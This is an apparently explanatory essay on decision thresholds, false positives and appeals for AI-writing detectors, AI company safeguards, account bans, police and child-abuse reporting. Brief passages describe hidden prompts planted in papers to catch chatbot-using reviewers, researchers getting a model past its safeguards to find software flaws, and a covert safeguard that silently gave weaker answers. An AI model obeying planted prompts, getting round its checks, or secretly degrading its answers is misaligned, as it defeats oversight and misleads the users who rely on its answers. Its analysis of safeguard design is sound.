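Detectors can also be unfair among people who break the rules, by catching some more often than others. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* found that Pangram missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, and that the miss rate depended strongly on which language model was used. If two authors broke the same rule in the same way, the one whose chatbot was less familiar to the detector would be more likely to escape detection.

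In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) prefers to judge the work itself. He recounts that three reputable journals recently sent him papers he considered largely AI-generated, with missing or incomplete disclosures. He told the editors, and all of them declined to act. Rejecting bad papers for being bad avoids any accusation, but someone has to read them first, and the NeurIPS chairs wanted to spare their reviewers that work. A well-written paper that broke the rule would also pass.

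### Traps and interviews

Other editors have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on style. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes a case at another leading AI conference, where some reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use language models. The organisers found that 506 of these reviewers had used them anyway, in 795 reviews (about 1% of the total). They didn't use a general AI-text detector, which was sensible because at a base rate of about 1%, roughly half the flags from the essay detector in the earlier examples would have been wrong. A person checked every flag, and the organisers then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the agreement.

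NeurIPS has tried hiding instructions to chatbots in the papers it sends to reviewers, to catch those who use AI dishonestly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes a reviewer called Auer, who saw some of these instructions after converting a PDF to a Word document. Auer wrongly assumed that the authors had planted them and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

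A journal editor can also question authors about their papers. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the journal's chief editors, picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected and invited their authors to talk. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third missed the meeting. Of the seven who came, three couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Shah rejected all ten papers.

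The sample is tiny, and Shah chose papers that were already in trouble, so the experiment can't show how often a nervous but honest author would fail. But an interview does test whether authors can take responsibility for what they submitted, which mattered to the NeurIPS chairs. Half-hour interviews about all 123 borderline position papers would have taken about 62 hours.

### Four policies for universities

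Some universities have switched their detectors off. Do recounts that several others in the US stepped back from automated detection at around the same time as Vanderbilt. The best argument for doing so is that a university shouldn't make honest students answer an accusation based on a tool whose errors it can't check case by case. However, instructors will still suspect people. Minnesota's graders and Munger both trusted their own sense of what AI writing looks like. Without a detector, each instructor sets their own threshold for suspicion, so it may vary from one marker to the next, and nobody knows the false positive rate.

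A second policy keeps the detector but uses its score only to start a conversation with the student. Do and Steptoe both recommend treating a score as a reason to look closer, and Do adds that the burden of proof shouldn't shift to the student. The main advantage of this policy is that mistakes are easy to correct, but the conversations take time. If the earlier essay detector flagged 990 of 10,000 essays, half-hour meetings would take 495 hours, and 90 honest students would have an uncomfortable meeting. The policy fails if the instructor has already decided that the student cheated, or if, as at Adelphi, the office treats the instructor's suspicion as a finding.

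Steptoe's advice to let students challenge the detector is fair but hard to put into practice. Turnitin says its model can't always explain an individual result in simple terms, so a student can't point to the sentence the model got wrong. The student can dispute the general error rate, or show that the detector also flags work written under supervision.

Capping the false positive rate makes the risk to innocent students explicit before anyone is accused. According to Do, universities should publish the rate they assume and apply it to their own number of submissions and share of international students. Turnitin can check old assignments if someone resubmits them, so a university with an archive from before ChatGPT could test Turnitin's figure itself by running the 299 essays needed to certify a 1% rate. A cap still can't justify a penalty by itself, because it doesn't account for the base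 rate.

The fourth policy is to change the assessment. Steptoe suggests supervised writing, oral exams and work that students hand in as a series of drafts. Supervision protects grades even from cheating that no detector would catch, and it requires no accusation. But giving 300 students a 15-minute oral exam each takes 75 hours, some students speak much less well than they write, and a dissertation takes too long to write in an exam hall.

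Redesign also changes the right threshold for the coursework that remains. Suppose an essay counts for half of a course grade and the cost ratio for a misconduct penalty is 10, so the penalty requires a 91% probability of guilt. If the university cuts the essay's weight to a tenth and assesses the rest under supervision, a student who cheats undetected gains only a fifth as much. A wrongly penalized student still faces the same distress and disciplinary record. If these make up most of the harm of a false accusation, the cost ratio rises to nearly 50, and the penalty requires a probability of about 98%.

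## Blocked requests, suspended accounts and police reports at AI companies

An AI company usually has seconds to decide whether to answer a stranger and can't question them first, whereas a university that doubts an essay can set a supervised exam. The company can respond to weak evidence with actions mild enough that a mistake does little harm, and keep harsher actions for cases where it knows more.

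| Action | Usual evidence | Threshold | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a request to a weaker model | One exchange | A small chance of harm | The user still gets an answer |
| Refusing a request | One exchange | A somewhat larger chance | The user can rephrase or go elsewhere |
| Suspending or banning an account | Several conversations, sometimes with human review | A serious or repeated violation | An appeal, which can take weeks |
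| Reporting a user to the police | The same, plus a deeper investigation | "Imminent and credible risk" | Nobody can take back a police visit |
| Reporting an image of child abuse | A match with a known image, or a classifier's score | Depends on the method | An investigation may already have begun |

### Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why, using cybersecurity as the example. Some requests are clearly safe, a few are clearly dangerous, and others are ambiguous, such as looking for security flaws in software, which both defenders and attackers do. The classifiers block the dangerous and ambiguous requests, and also a band of probably harmless ones that Anthropic calls the safety margin.

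The margin makes misses rarer because it still catches dangerous requests that look a little safer than they are. It also limits the damage when someone fools a classifier, since many such tricks unlock only requests in the margin, which were unlikely to be dangerous. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and in biology its margin covered almost everything.

When Fable 5 flagged a biology request, the system told the user and passed the request to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it. This makes it easier to defend flagging requests on weaker evidence. In the earlier biology example, a wrong refusal cost $50 and a missed dangerous request cost $10,000 on average. Suppose a diversion costs an innocent biologist only $5, because the weaker model answers most of the question, and still prevents $9,000 of the $10,000 in harm. Suppose also that a ban costs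 an innocent user a further $1,000 and prevents only a further $1,000 of harm, since the request has already failed. Diversion, refusal and a ban then each have their own threshold.

| Step | Extra harm if innocent | Extra harm prevented if guilty | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert instead of answering | $5 | $9,000 | 0.06% |
| Refuse instead of diverting | $45 | $1,000 | 4.3% |
| Ban as well as refusing | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% |

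Without a weaker model to fall back on, the company would refuse every request above 0.5%. The fallback spares many people a refusal, but it also applies to requests between 0.06% and 0.5%, which the company would otherwise have answered with the stronger model.

The $5 cost depends on how much weaker the substitute model is, and the gap between the two models can grow quickly. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the model's September successor, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, while Opus 5, which takes over its biology requests, scored 29.0%. A professional biologist also incurs the $5 cost on nearly every request.

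Anthropic said it accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and legitimate research can look just like misuse. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. The alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, which would also have kept it from programmers and lawyers.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. The 85% drop in diversions mostly helped clinicians and people with questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so virologists may have seen almost no drop. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

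The 85% figure also doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests. A company can cut false positives by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic attributes the reduction to a better classifier and says it checked that harmful requests would "still generally trigger" it. That is reassuring, but miss rates from before and after the change would answer the question directly.

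### A block that prevented little

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government put export controls on it because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that stops the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic said that block prevented very little. In its tests, several weaker models, including ones from other companies, could find the same flaws. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a miss does almost no extra harm, and the cost rule gives a high threshold. But Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 while the controls lasted, so a miss was enormously expensive for the company. Programmers faced more false alarms as a result. The government may have seen risks the tests didn't cover, which would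 support the decision.

Anthropic loosened its restrictions for Fable 5.1. Users may now look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them, and Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Some of that drop comes from permitting what the old rules prohibited, so it isn't all due to better accuracy.

Some false alarms start with text the user didn't write. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, and any of these can trigger a diversion. Users of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, complained that its classifier blocked Russian prompts, teaching material on cybersecurity and work on protein structures. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more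 than 30 such reports in April 2026. This count can't give a false positive rate, because nobody knows how many users had the same problem and didn't report it.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, and gave deliberately weaker answers without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the backlash to a paragraph deep in a 319-page technical document. Anthropic defended the safeguard by saying it avoided speeding up the people most willing to break its terms.

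Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, was appalled to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible, which addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection to the restriction.

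Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Part of the reason is probably that attackers can learn from a visible block which attempts failed. A hidden block can be narrower because it doesn't reveal this. Anthropic chose to accept more errors that people could see rather than fewer hidden ones.

Making the block visible was probably the right choice, because a hidden false positive does more harm. An innocent researcher who sees that a request was blocked can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for a week. Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so the company is less likely to find out how often its classifier is wrong.

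Hidden safeguards also give users reason to distrust answers that nobody tampered with. Anthropic expected this one to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If 5% of ordinary answers are poor anyway, a poor answer to a typical user is only 0.6% likely to be deliberate. But for an AI researcher with 5% of requests in the restricted area, it's about 51% likely, which is good reason to distrust every disappointing answer.

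### How verification changes the threshold

The June export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until July 1, including users the controls did not bar.

Checking who people are sorts them into groups with different base rates of malicious intent. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with attack tools, of whom 100 are malicious and the rest are security professionals. All apply for verification, which passes 60% of the professionals and 0.6% of the malicious applicants. The company refuses a request if it is more than about 1% likely to be malicious, a cost ratio of 0.01.

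| Group | Share who are malicious | Likelihood ratio needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the check | 1% | 1 |
| People who passed | 0.01% | 99 |
| People who didn't pass | 2.4% | 0.4 |

The probability threshold is the same in all three rows. Verified users get a looser score threshold because it takes much stronger evidence to raise the probability for one of them to 1%. The company refuses requests from people who didn't pass the check unless the request looks clearly safer than average, which amounts to a safety margin. About 3,960 of these people are honest, and the check has left them worse off.

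Verified users also get more powerful help, so missing misuse by one of them does more harm. If a miss did ten times as much harm, the ratio needed in the middle row would fall from 99 to about 10. Verifying a person does little good if someone else can get into the account, so both big programmes ask for more than an identity document.

### Who gets verified access

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic moved the same way in October, when it replaced a single level of looser cyber safeguards with three levels. Its generally available models still block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

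The rules come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and from OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, its equivalent.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Analysing malware, confirming security flaws | Users of the free plan |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Individuals and organisations on smaller plans |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | The same, and most infrastructure operators |
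| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work | Individuals who are under 18, or lack a paid plan or a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Individuals, with a few exceptions |

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. A skilled freelancer can't get that tier, whatever their record. Organisations are probably easier to check and hold responsible, but the rule shuts out honest people for a reason that has little to do with how dangerous they are.

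Several requirements do more to protect the account than to vet the person using it. Members of Anthropic's Defense tier who connect by API must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 they can't use long-lived keys. In the case described earlier, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks. Replacing the key weekly would have cut them off sooner, unless they could steal the next key too.

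OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This concerns the harm a false positive would do, not the base rate. Wrongly blocking someone who protects a hospital network does more harm than wrongly blocking a hobbyist.

Safeguards loosened for approved users can still leave most sensitive requests unanswered. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that in one test of sensitive cyber requests, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol model answered 1.5%, the Daybreak Blue version about 2%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialist model, 57.3%. Blue members may notice more difference in everyday defensive work, which that test didn't target. Approved exemptions can also fail to take effect, and some of the Opus 4.7 complaints came from people whose exemptions the system didn't recognise when they connected by API.

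Access in biology is narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI judges them partly on their biosafety and security. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and had only just enrolled the first participants when it released Fable 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, was then available only to a set of US organisations. Narrower access makes sense if one missed case could kill thousands, but a scientist at a small institute abroad may have no way to show that they are harmless. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that the newest model still diverts many biology queries.

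### When signals add up to a ban

A company can block a request because that request alone looks suspicious, but it can consider everything an account has done when deciding whether to ban it. Under Bayes' rule, the company multiplies the odds that the account belongs to a serious misuser by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. In this invented example, one account in 10,000 belongs to a serious misuser, and each likelihood ratio already accounts for the events listed above it.

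| What the company learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.01% |
| The user asks for a tool that breaks into servers | 50 | 0.5% |
| After a refusal, the user asks again in other words | 4 | 2% |
| The user names a real company's server as the target | 100 | 67% |
| The user produces a contract to test that server | 0.05 | 9% |

At a probability of 67%, a ban is justified if a wrong ban is as bad as a miss, but not if it's ten times as bad. The contract in the last row could be a forgery, so it doesn't bring the probability back to where it started. The company would learn about the contract only by asking, which is a good reason to send a question or a warning before a ban.

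A warning also produces evidence, because someone who misunderstood the rules will usually stop, while a determined misuser may not. But an innocent security researcher will also continue, since they have nothing to correct, so continuing after a warning counts against a user only if they had a way to explain themselves.

The companies' published rules differ mainly in how much patience they promise:

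- Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warning, suspension and termination as possible responses to a violation. As described earlier, the company may also watch repeat offenders more closely.
- OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it finds a bannable offence, and has "zero tolerance" for using its tools to help commit violence. It may ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones.
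- Google, in its statement about Noah's account, described a warning followed by the loss of the AI service alone.

None of these rules specifies how many violations lead to a ban. Leaving the number out stops people from deliberately committing violations up to the limit, but an innocent user with two warnings can't tell how close they are to losing their account.

### One account with thousands of users

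Many of an AI company's customers are developers whose apps send thousands of people's requests through one API account. Suppose an app has 50,000 users and one in 10,000 is malicious. The chance that the app has at least one malicious user is over 99%. If each user has ten conversations a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of those conversations, the account also gets about 500 false flags a month.

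Counting flags per account would therefore get every popular app banned. Some of the flags would be correct, but the developer would still have done nothing wrong. It is fairer to judge an account by the share of its conversations that are flagged, and by what the developer does after hearing about an offender. If the developer can tell the AI company which flags came from the same person, the company can block that person and leave the app running.

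Verification doesn't pass from a developer to the developer's customers either. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from extending their access to outside users. Anthropic allows a security firm's staff to use Claude for a client if the client receives only reviewed results. It can also approve some defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anyone who serves customers without approval can lose access to the programme.

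Under a system that Anthropic began introducing this autumn, business customers keep their data on their own cloud infrastructure, and by default their own staff carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets, and the customer's staff may recognise legitimate work that an outsider would misread. But a wrongly flagged employee has to explain a conversation that seemed private to their employer.

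### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old whose account OpenAI had banned the previous June killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected the account with systems that scan for misuse, including activity that might further violence. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the conversations described violent scenarios.

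OpenAI didn't tell the police. CGTN (2026), citing The Verge, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI weighs privacy against public safety and tries to avoid the unintended consequences of reporting too many people. Most people who write about violence are venting, writing fiction or frightened of their own thoughts, and sending armed police to their homes could seriously harm them.

OpenAI's threshold at the time, "credible and imminent planning", tests both how likely an attack is and how soon it would happen. The attack came about eight months later, so the account could have failed the test of imminence even if OpenAI had thought an attack fairly likely. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense when someone keeps watching, but the ban closed the account in which later warning signs would have appeared. O’Leary disclosed that the attacker had used a second account,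 which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed and the company discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

Besides loosening its criteria, OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the thresholds of the automated systems. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so some of that work probably came before the attack. The letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria. Doing so would take little work whenever a company lowers its reporting threshold, because staff have already reviewed those accounts once.

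By April, OpenAI said it was investigating a small number of cases separately and in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the risk. It still notifies the police only of an "imminent and credible" risk. Outsiders can't tell how far the threshold has moved, because that phrase has hardly changed even though OpenAI's decision about the same account has.

### How likely an attack should be before a report

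Suppose a company bans 10,000 people a year over violent content, and five of them will go on to attack someone. Suppose also that an unnecessary police visit does $10,000 of harm, an attack does $100 million, and reporting a future attacker prevents the attack one time in five. A correct report is therefore worth $20 million on average, and under the cost rule the company should report anyone with more than a 0.05% chance of attacking. That is also the average risk among the 10,000, so if the company couldn't tell who was more dangerous, reporting them all would do about as much harm as good.

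The police couldn't do much with thousands of reports. If each got so little attention that reporting a real attacker prevented the attack only one time in 50, the threshold would rise to 0.5%. It would be better to find the most worrying cases first. If investigators could pick out 200 people who included three of the five attackers, each would have a 1.5% chance of attacking, and reporting all 200 would be justified at either threshold. The other 9,800 would average about 0.02%, which is too low to justify a report.

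So even a well-chosen report would usually be about someone who was never going to hurt anyone. That's tolerable only if the police treat the report as a reason to check on the person, not as proof that they're dangerous. The $10,000 figure could also be far too low. If one visit in 1,000 led to a death, and a death counts as $10 million, deaths alone would add $10,000 per visit and double the figure. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, which removes both the warning and the chance to talk them down.

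### Known and new images of child abuse

Reporting child sexual abuse images doesn't require predicting a future crime, because possessing them is already a crime. A company can still be wrong about whether an image is what it seems to be, and two detection methods produce very different results.

Hash-matching software turns each uploaded image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. A person has already reviewed those images, so a false match requires an error in the list or two different images with nearly the same fingerprint. A classifier for new images estimates what a picture shows without any earlier human review, so it can wrongly flag a family's bath-time photo or a picture taken for a doctor as abuse.

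Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them, between January and June 2026.

| Source of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 |
| Grooming, trafficking and other risks to a child | 193 |

(These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254.)

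The base rate matters much more for the 2,018 than for the 12,614. Suppose users upload 100 million images, of which 100 are new images of abuse, and a classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless images. Fewer than 1% of its 10,090 flags would be right. If trained reviewers then cleared all but one in 1,000 of the flagged harmless images and confirmed 95% of the flagged abuse images, about 90% of the resulting reports would be right. A system that matched fingerprints and made one error in a billion would average 0.1 false matches on the same uploads.

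A new image is worth sending to a reviewer even at a low classifier score, although the evidence is weaker than for a known image. The new image may show a child whom nobody has found yet and whose abuse is still going on, so missing it could do far more harm than missing a known image, which may have circulated for years.

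## Appeals and what they reveal about errors

After a company has banned someone, or a university has found a student guilty, an appeal is usually the last chance to correct a mistake. It works like the confirmatory tests described earlier, with its own error rates, but the accused person decides whether it takes place.

In the accounts example, the reviewers upheld the flags on 86 misusers and 50 innocent users. Suppose the company bans them all, and the appeal reviewer reinstates 80% of the innocent users who appeal and 10% of the misusers who do.

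| | Misusers | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 86 | 50 |
| Appeal | 20 | 30 |
| Get their accounts back | 2 | 24 |
| Still banned | 84 | 26 |

The share of bans that are correct rises from 63% to 76%. But 26 innocent people are still banned, 20 of them because they never appealed.

The reviewer overturned 26 of the 50 bans that were appealed, so the overturn rate, or the share of appeals that succeed, is 52%. Only 37% of all bans were wrong. If all 86 misusers had appealed, the same reviewer would have overturned 28% of the appealed bans. An overturn rate therefore depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions were wrong.

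### What makes an appeal informative

An appeal adds little if the reviewer looks at the same score and draws the same conclusion. The accused person has to know the reasons for the decision and see the evidence, because someone with a thousand conversations can't guess which one needs explaining. A company can name the conversation and the rule without revealing the score or the threshold, since revealing those would mostly help people who misuse the system.

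The reviewer should also be someone who did not make the original decision. At Adelphi, the officer who decided Orion Newby's case also rejected his appeal. If the original decision-makers heard the appeals in the table and cleared only 20% of the innocent users, 6 people would get their accounts back instead of 24.

New evidence, such as drafts or a contract to test a server, helps most because it is less likely to share the classifier's mistakes. If a reviewer reverses a decision because of a new document, the original decision may have been sensible given the evidence at the time. If the reviewer disagrees on the same evidence, someone probably made a mistake. If the company gives a guilty user a second chance, there was no mistake. A company that recorded the reason for each reversal would learn much more than from the overturn rate alone.

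Finally, appeals need a deadline for the reply, since a student cleared after graduation or a business reinstated after losing its customers gets little from winning. Anthropic warns banned users that replies are taking longer than normal but doesn't promise a date. Even slow appeals can help an institution find its errors. The NeurIPS chairs refused appeals against 178 rejections, so they gave up an easy way to find out how many were wrong.

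### When an appeal justifies a lower threshold

It's tempting to set a low threshold for bans and rely on appeals to fix the mistakes. This works only if most wrongly accused people appeal, the reviewer recognises them, and a reversal undoes most of the harm. Write *a* for the share of innocent people who appeal, *v* for the share of those whom the reviewer clears, and *u* for the share of the harm that a reversal undoes. The average harm of a false positive is then:

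C_FP × (1 − *a* × *v* × *u*)

Suppose the cost ratio without appeals is 10, so the decision requires a 91% probability of guilt.

| Innocent people who appeal | Cleared on appeal | Harm that a reversal undoes | New cost ratio | Act if guilt is more probable than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 | 91% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 9.2 | 90% |
| All | 90% | 20% | 8.2 | 89% |

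Only the second row justifies a much lower threshold. Even 66% is slightly too low, because some guilty people will win their appeals and every appeal takes someone's time.

Institutions can do a lot to make the harm of a false accusation reversible. A university can postpone a penalty until the appeal is over, since a student with an undeserved mark endangers no one in the meantime. An AI company can't leave a suspected attacker's account open, but it can keep the data. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, although it may restrict what some of them can download. A police visit can't be undone, so a right of appeal does almost nothing to justify a lower threshold for reporting someone to the police.

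### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. Here are those figures alongside the three earlier half-years.

| | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Bans appealed | Appeals overturned | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
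| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest half-year, Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose roughly eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. The classifiers may have become less accurate, or the reviewers more generous. Anthropic may also have started banning a different mix of people. Its figures are not enough to determine which of these changes occurred.

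Anthropic has also changed how it describes the bans. In February and August 2025, it described them as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The new wording can't by itself explain the jump, because it already applied to the 1.45 million bans in late 2025.

The percentages are also slightly imprecise because an appeal may concern a ban from the previous half-year, and some appeals may still be undecided. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were undecided, Anthropic would have overturned the ban in 14% of the rest.

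### What the overturn rate can't show

A low success rate for appeals is consistent with reckless banning, but also with nearly all the bans being right. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report, treats the low rate as proof of reckless banning, arguing that most people who bother to appeal are serious users and that appeals are therefore close to useless. It would be equally mistaken to conclude from the last column that only 0.37% of bans were wrong.

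A third mistake is to apply the overturn rate for appeals to all bans. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. This estimate would be reasonable if appellants were a random sample of banned users and reviewers never made errors, but neither is likely. The next table gives two hypothetical explanations that both fit the published figures.

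| | Few wrong bans | Many wrong bans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 60,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 42,000 (70%) | 200,000 (10%) |
| Wrongly banned users reinstated | 39,900 (95%) | 40,000 (20%) |
| Rule-breakers who appeal | 356,000 | 198,000 |
| Rule-breakers reinstated | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| **Total appeals** | **398,000** | **398,000** |
| **Total overturned** | **42,000** | **42,000** |

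In the left column, most innocent people appeal, and nearly all of those who do get their accounts back. In the right column, most don't appeal, and reviewers reject most of those who do. The number of wrong bans differs by a factor of 33, but readers can't tell from the published figures which column applies.

The mix of banned accounts makes this estimate even less reliable. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban, alongside repeated violations of the usage policy. Many of the 11.4 million were probably also spare accounts that spammers or resellers had created in bulk, though Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown. Someone with 1,000 spare accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban. Suppose 10.4 million of the bans were correct bans on such accounts, and none were appealed. Then about 40% of the remaining million users appealed, and applying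 the overturn rate to that whole million gives about 106,000 wrong bans instead of 1.2 million.

Some rule-breakers, however, have a lot to lose, so they have good reason to appeal even when they are guilty. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

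The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that are banned, not the share of bans that are wrong, so calculating it requires the number of innocent accounts as well as the number of wrong bans. If Anthropic had 100 million innocent accounts, the rate would be 0.06% in the left column and 2% in the right.

### Auditing a random sample of bans

A company can estimate how many of its bans are wrong by reviewing a random sample of them again, appealed or not. Suppose auditors review 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans and judge 100 of them (5%) to be wrong. The share for all bans is then probably between 4% and 6%, or about 460,000 to 680,000 accounts. At half an hour per ban, the audit would take 1,000 hours. A sample of 200 would be enough to distinguish the two explanations above, because auditors would expect to find about one wrong ban if the left column were true and 35 if the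 right column were.

The audit should be blind, like the reviews described earlier, so the company could mix in accounts that reviewers had flagged and then cleared. Sampling bans for fraud, violence and location separately would also help, because hundreds of easy location cases could otherwise hide a serious problem with one classifier.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly object to 2% of correct bans and recognise only 80% of wrong ones, Rogan and Gladen's correction lowers a measured wrong-ban rate of 5% to 3.8%. A harder problem is that the file may not contain the evidence that would clear someone. The company could briefly explain to everyone in the sample what it suspected and invite them to reply. Many wouldn't answer, but some innocent people who had found the ordinary appeal too daunting would.

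Companies already do some of this checking. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online services, requires annual moderation reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that human raters periodically check its classifiers' outputs. Its main figure was a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test, which doesn't show how often OpenAI closes the wrong account. Publishing the share of sampled bans that raters thought were wrong would be far more useful, and it wouldn't reveal any thresholds.

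Universities have the opposite problem: they handle too few appeals to estimate an overturn rate precisely. If a university heard 20 appeals in a year and upheld 4, its long-run overturn rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. (The Australian Catholic University dismissed around a quarter of its referrals, as mentioned earlier, but that isn't an overturn rate because a referral comes before a finding.) A university with 200 findings a year could instead have an outside panel reread all of them.

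### Who appeals, and what happens when software answers

People are more likely to appeal if they have time, write confidently and stand to lose something important. Some people can't start an appeal. Anthropic's appeal form, for example, requires users to log in with the banned account, which may be impossible if a hacker has taken it over.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted them over alleged child abuse material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. Someone less persistent would still be banned, and anyone looking only at Meta's figures would have no reason to count the case as a mistake.

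Meta said in March 2026 that it would use AI more to judge violations and handle appeals. That month, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, for breaking its fraud rules. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal in an automated reply, ruled out further review and warned that it would permanently delete all her information. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review.

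Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The new tools may well be better at first decisions. But the value of an appeal depends on how often the second decision-maker notices the first one's mistakes, and software may repeat its own. If human staff would make 100 wrong bans and the AI makes 87, and everyone wrongly banned appeals, the AI could still leave more people wrongly banned if it reviewed its own decisions and corrected fewer mistakes than human reviewers would.

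| First decision | Appeal | Mistakes the appeal corrects | Wrong bans that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Another human | 80% | 20 |
| AI | Human | 80% | 17 |
| AI | The same AI | 20% | 70 |

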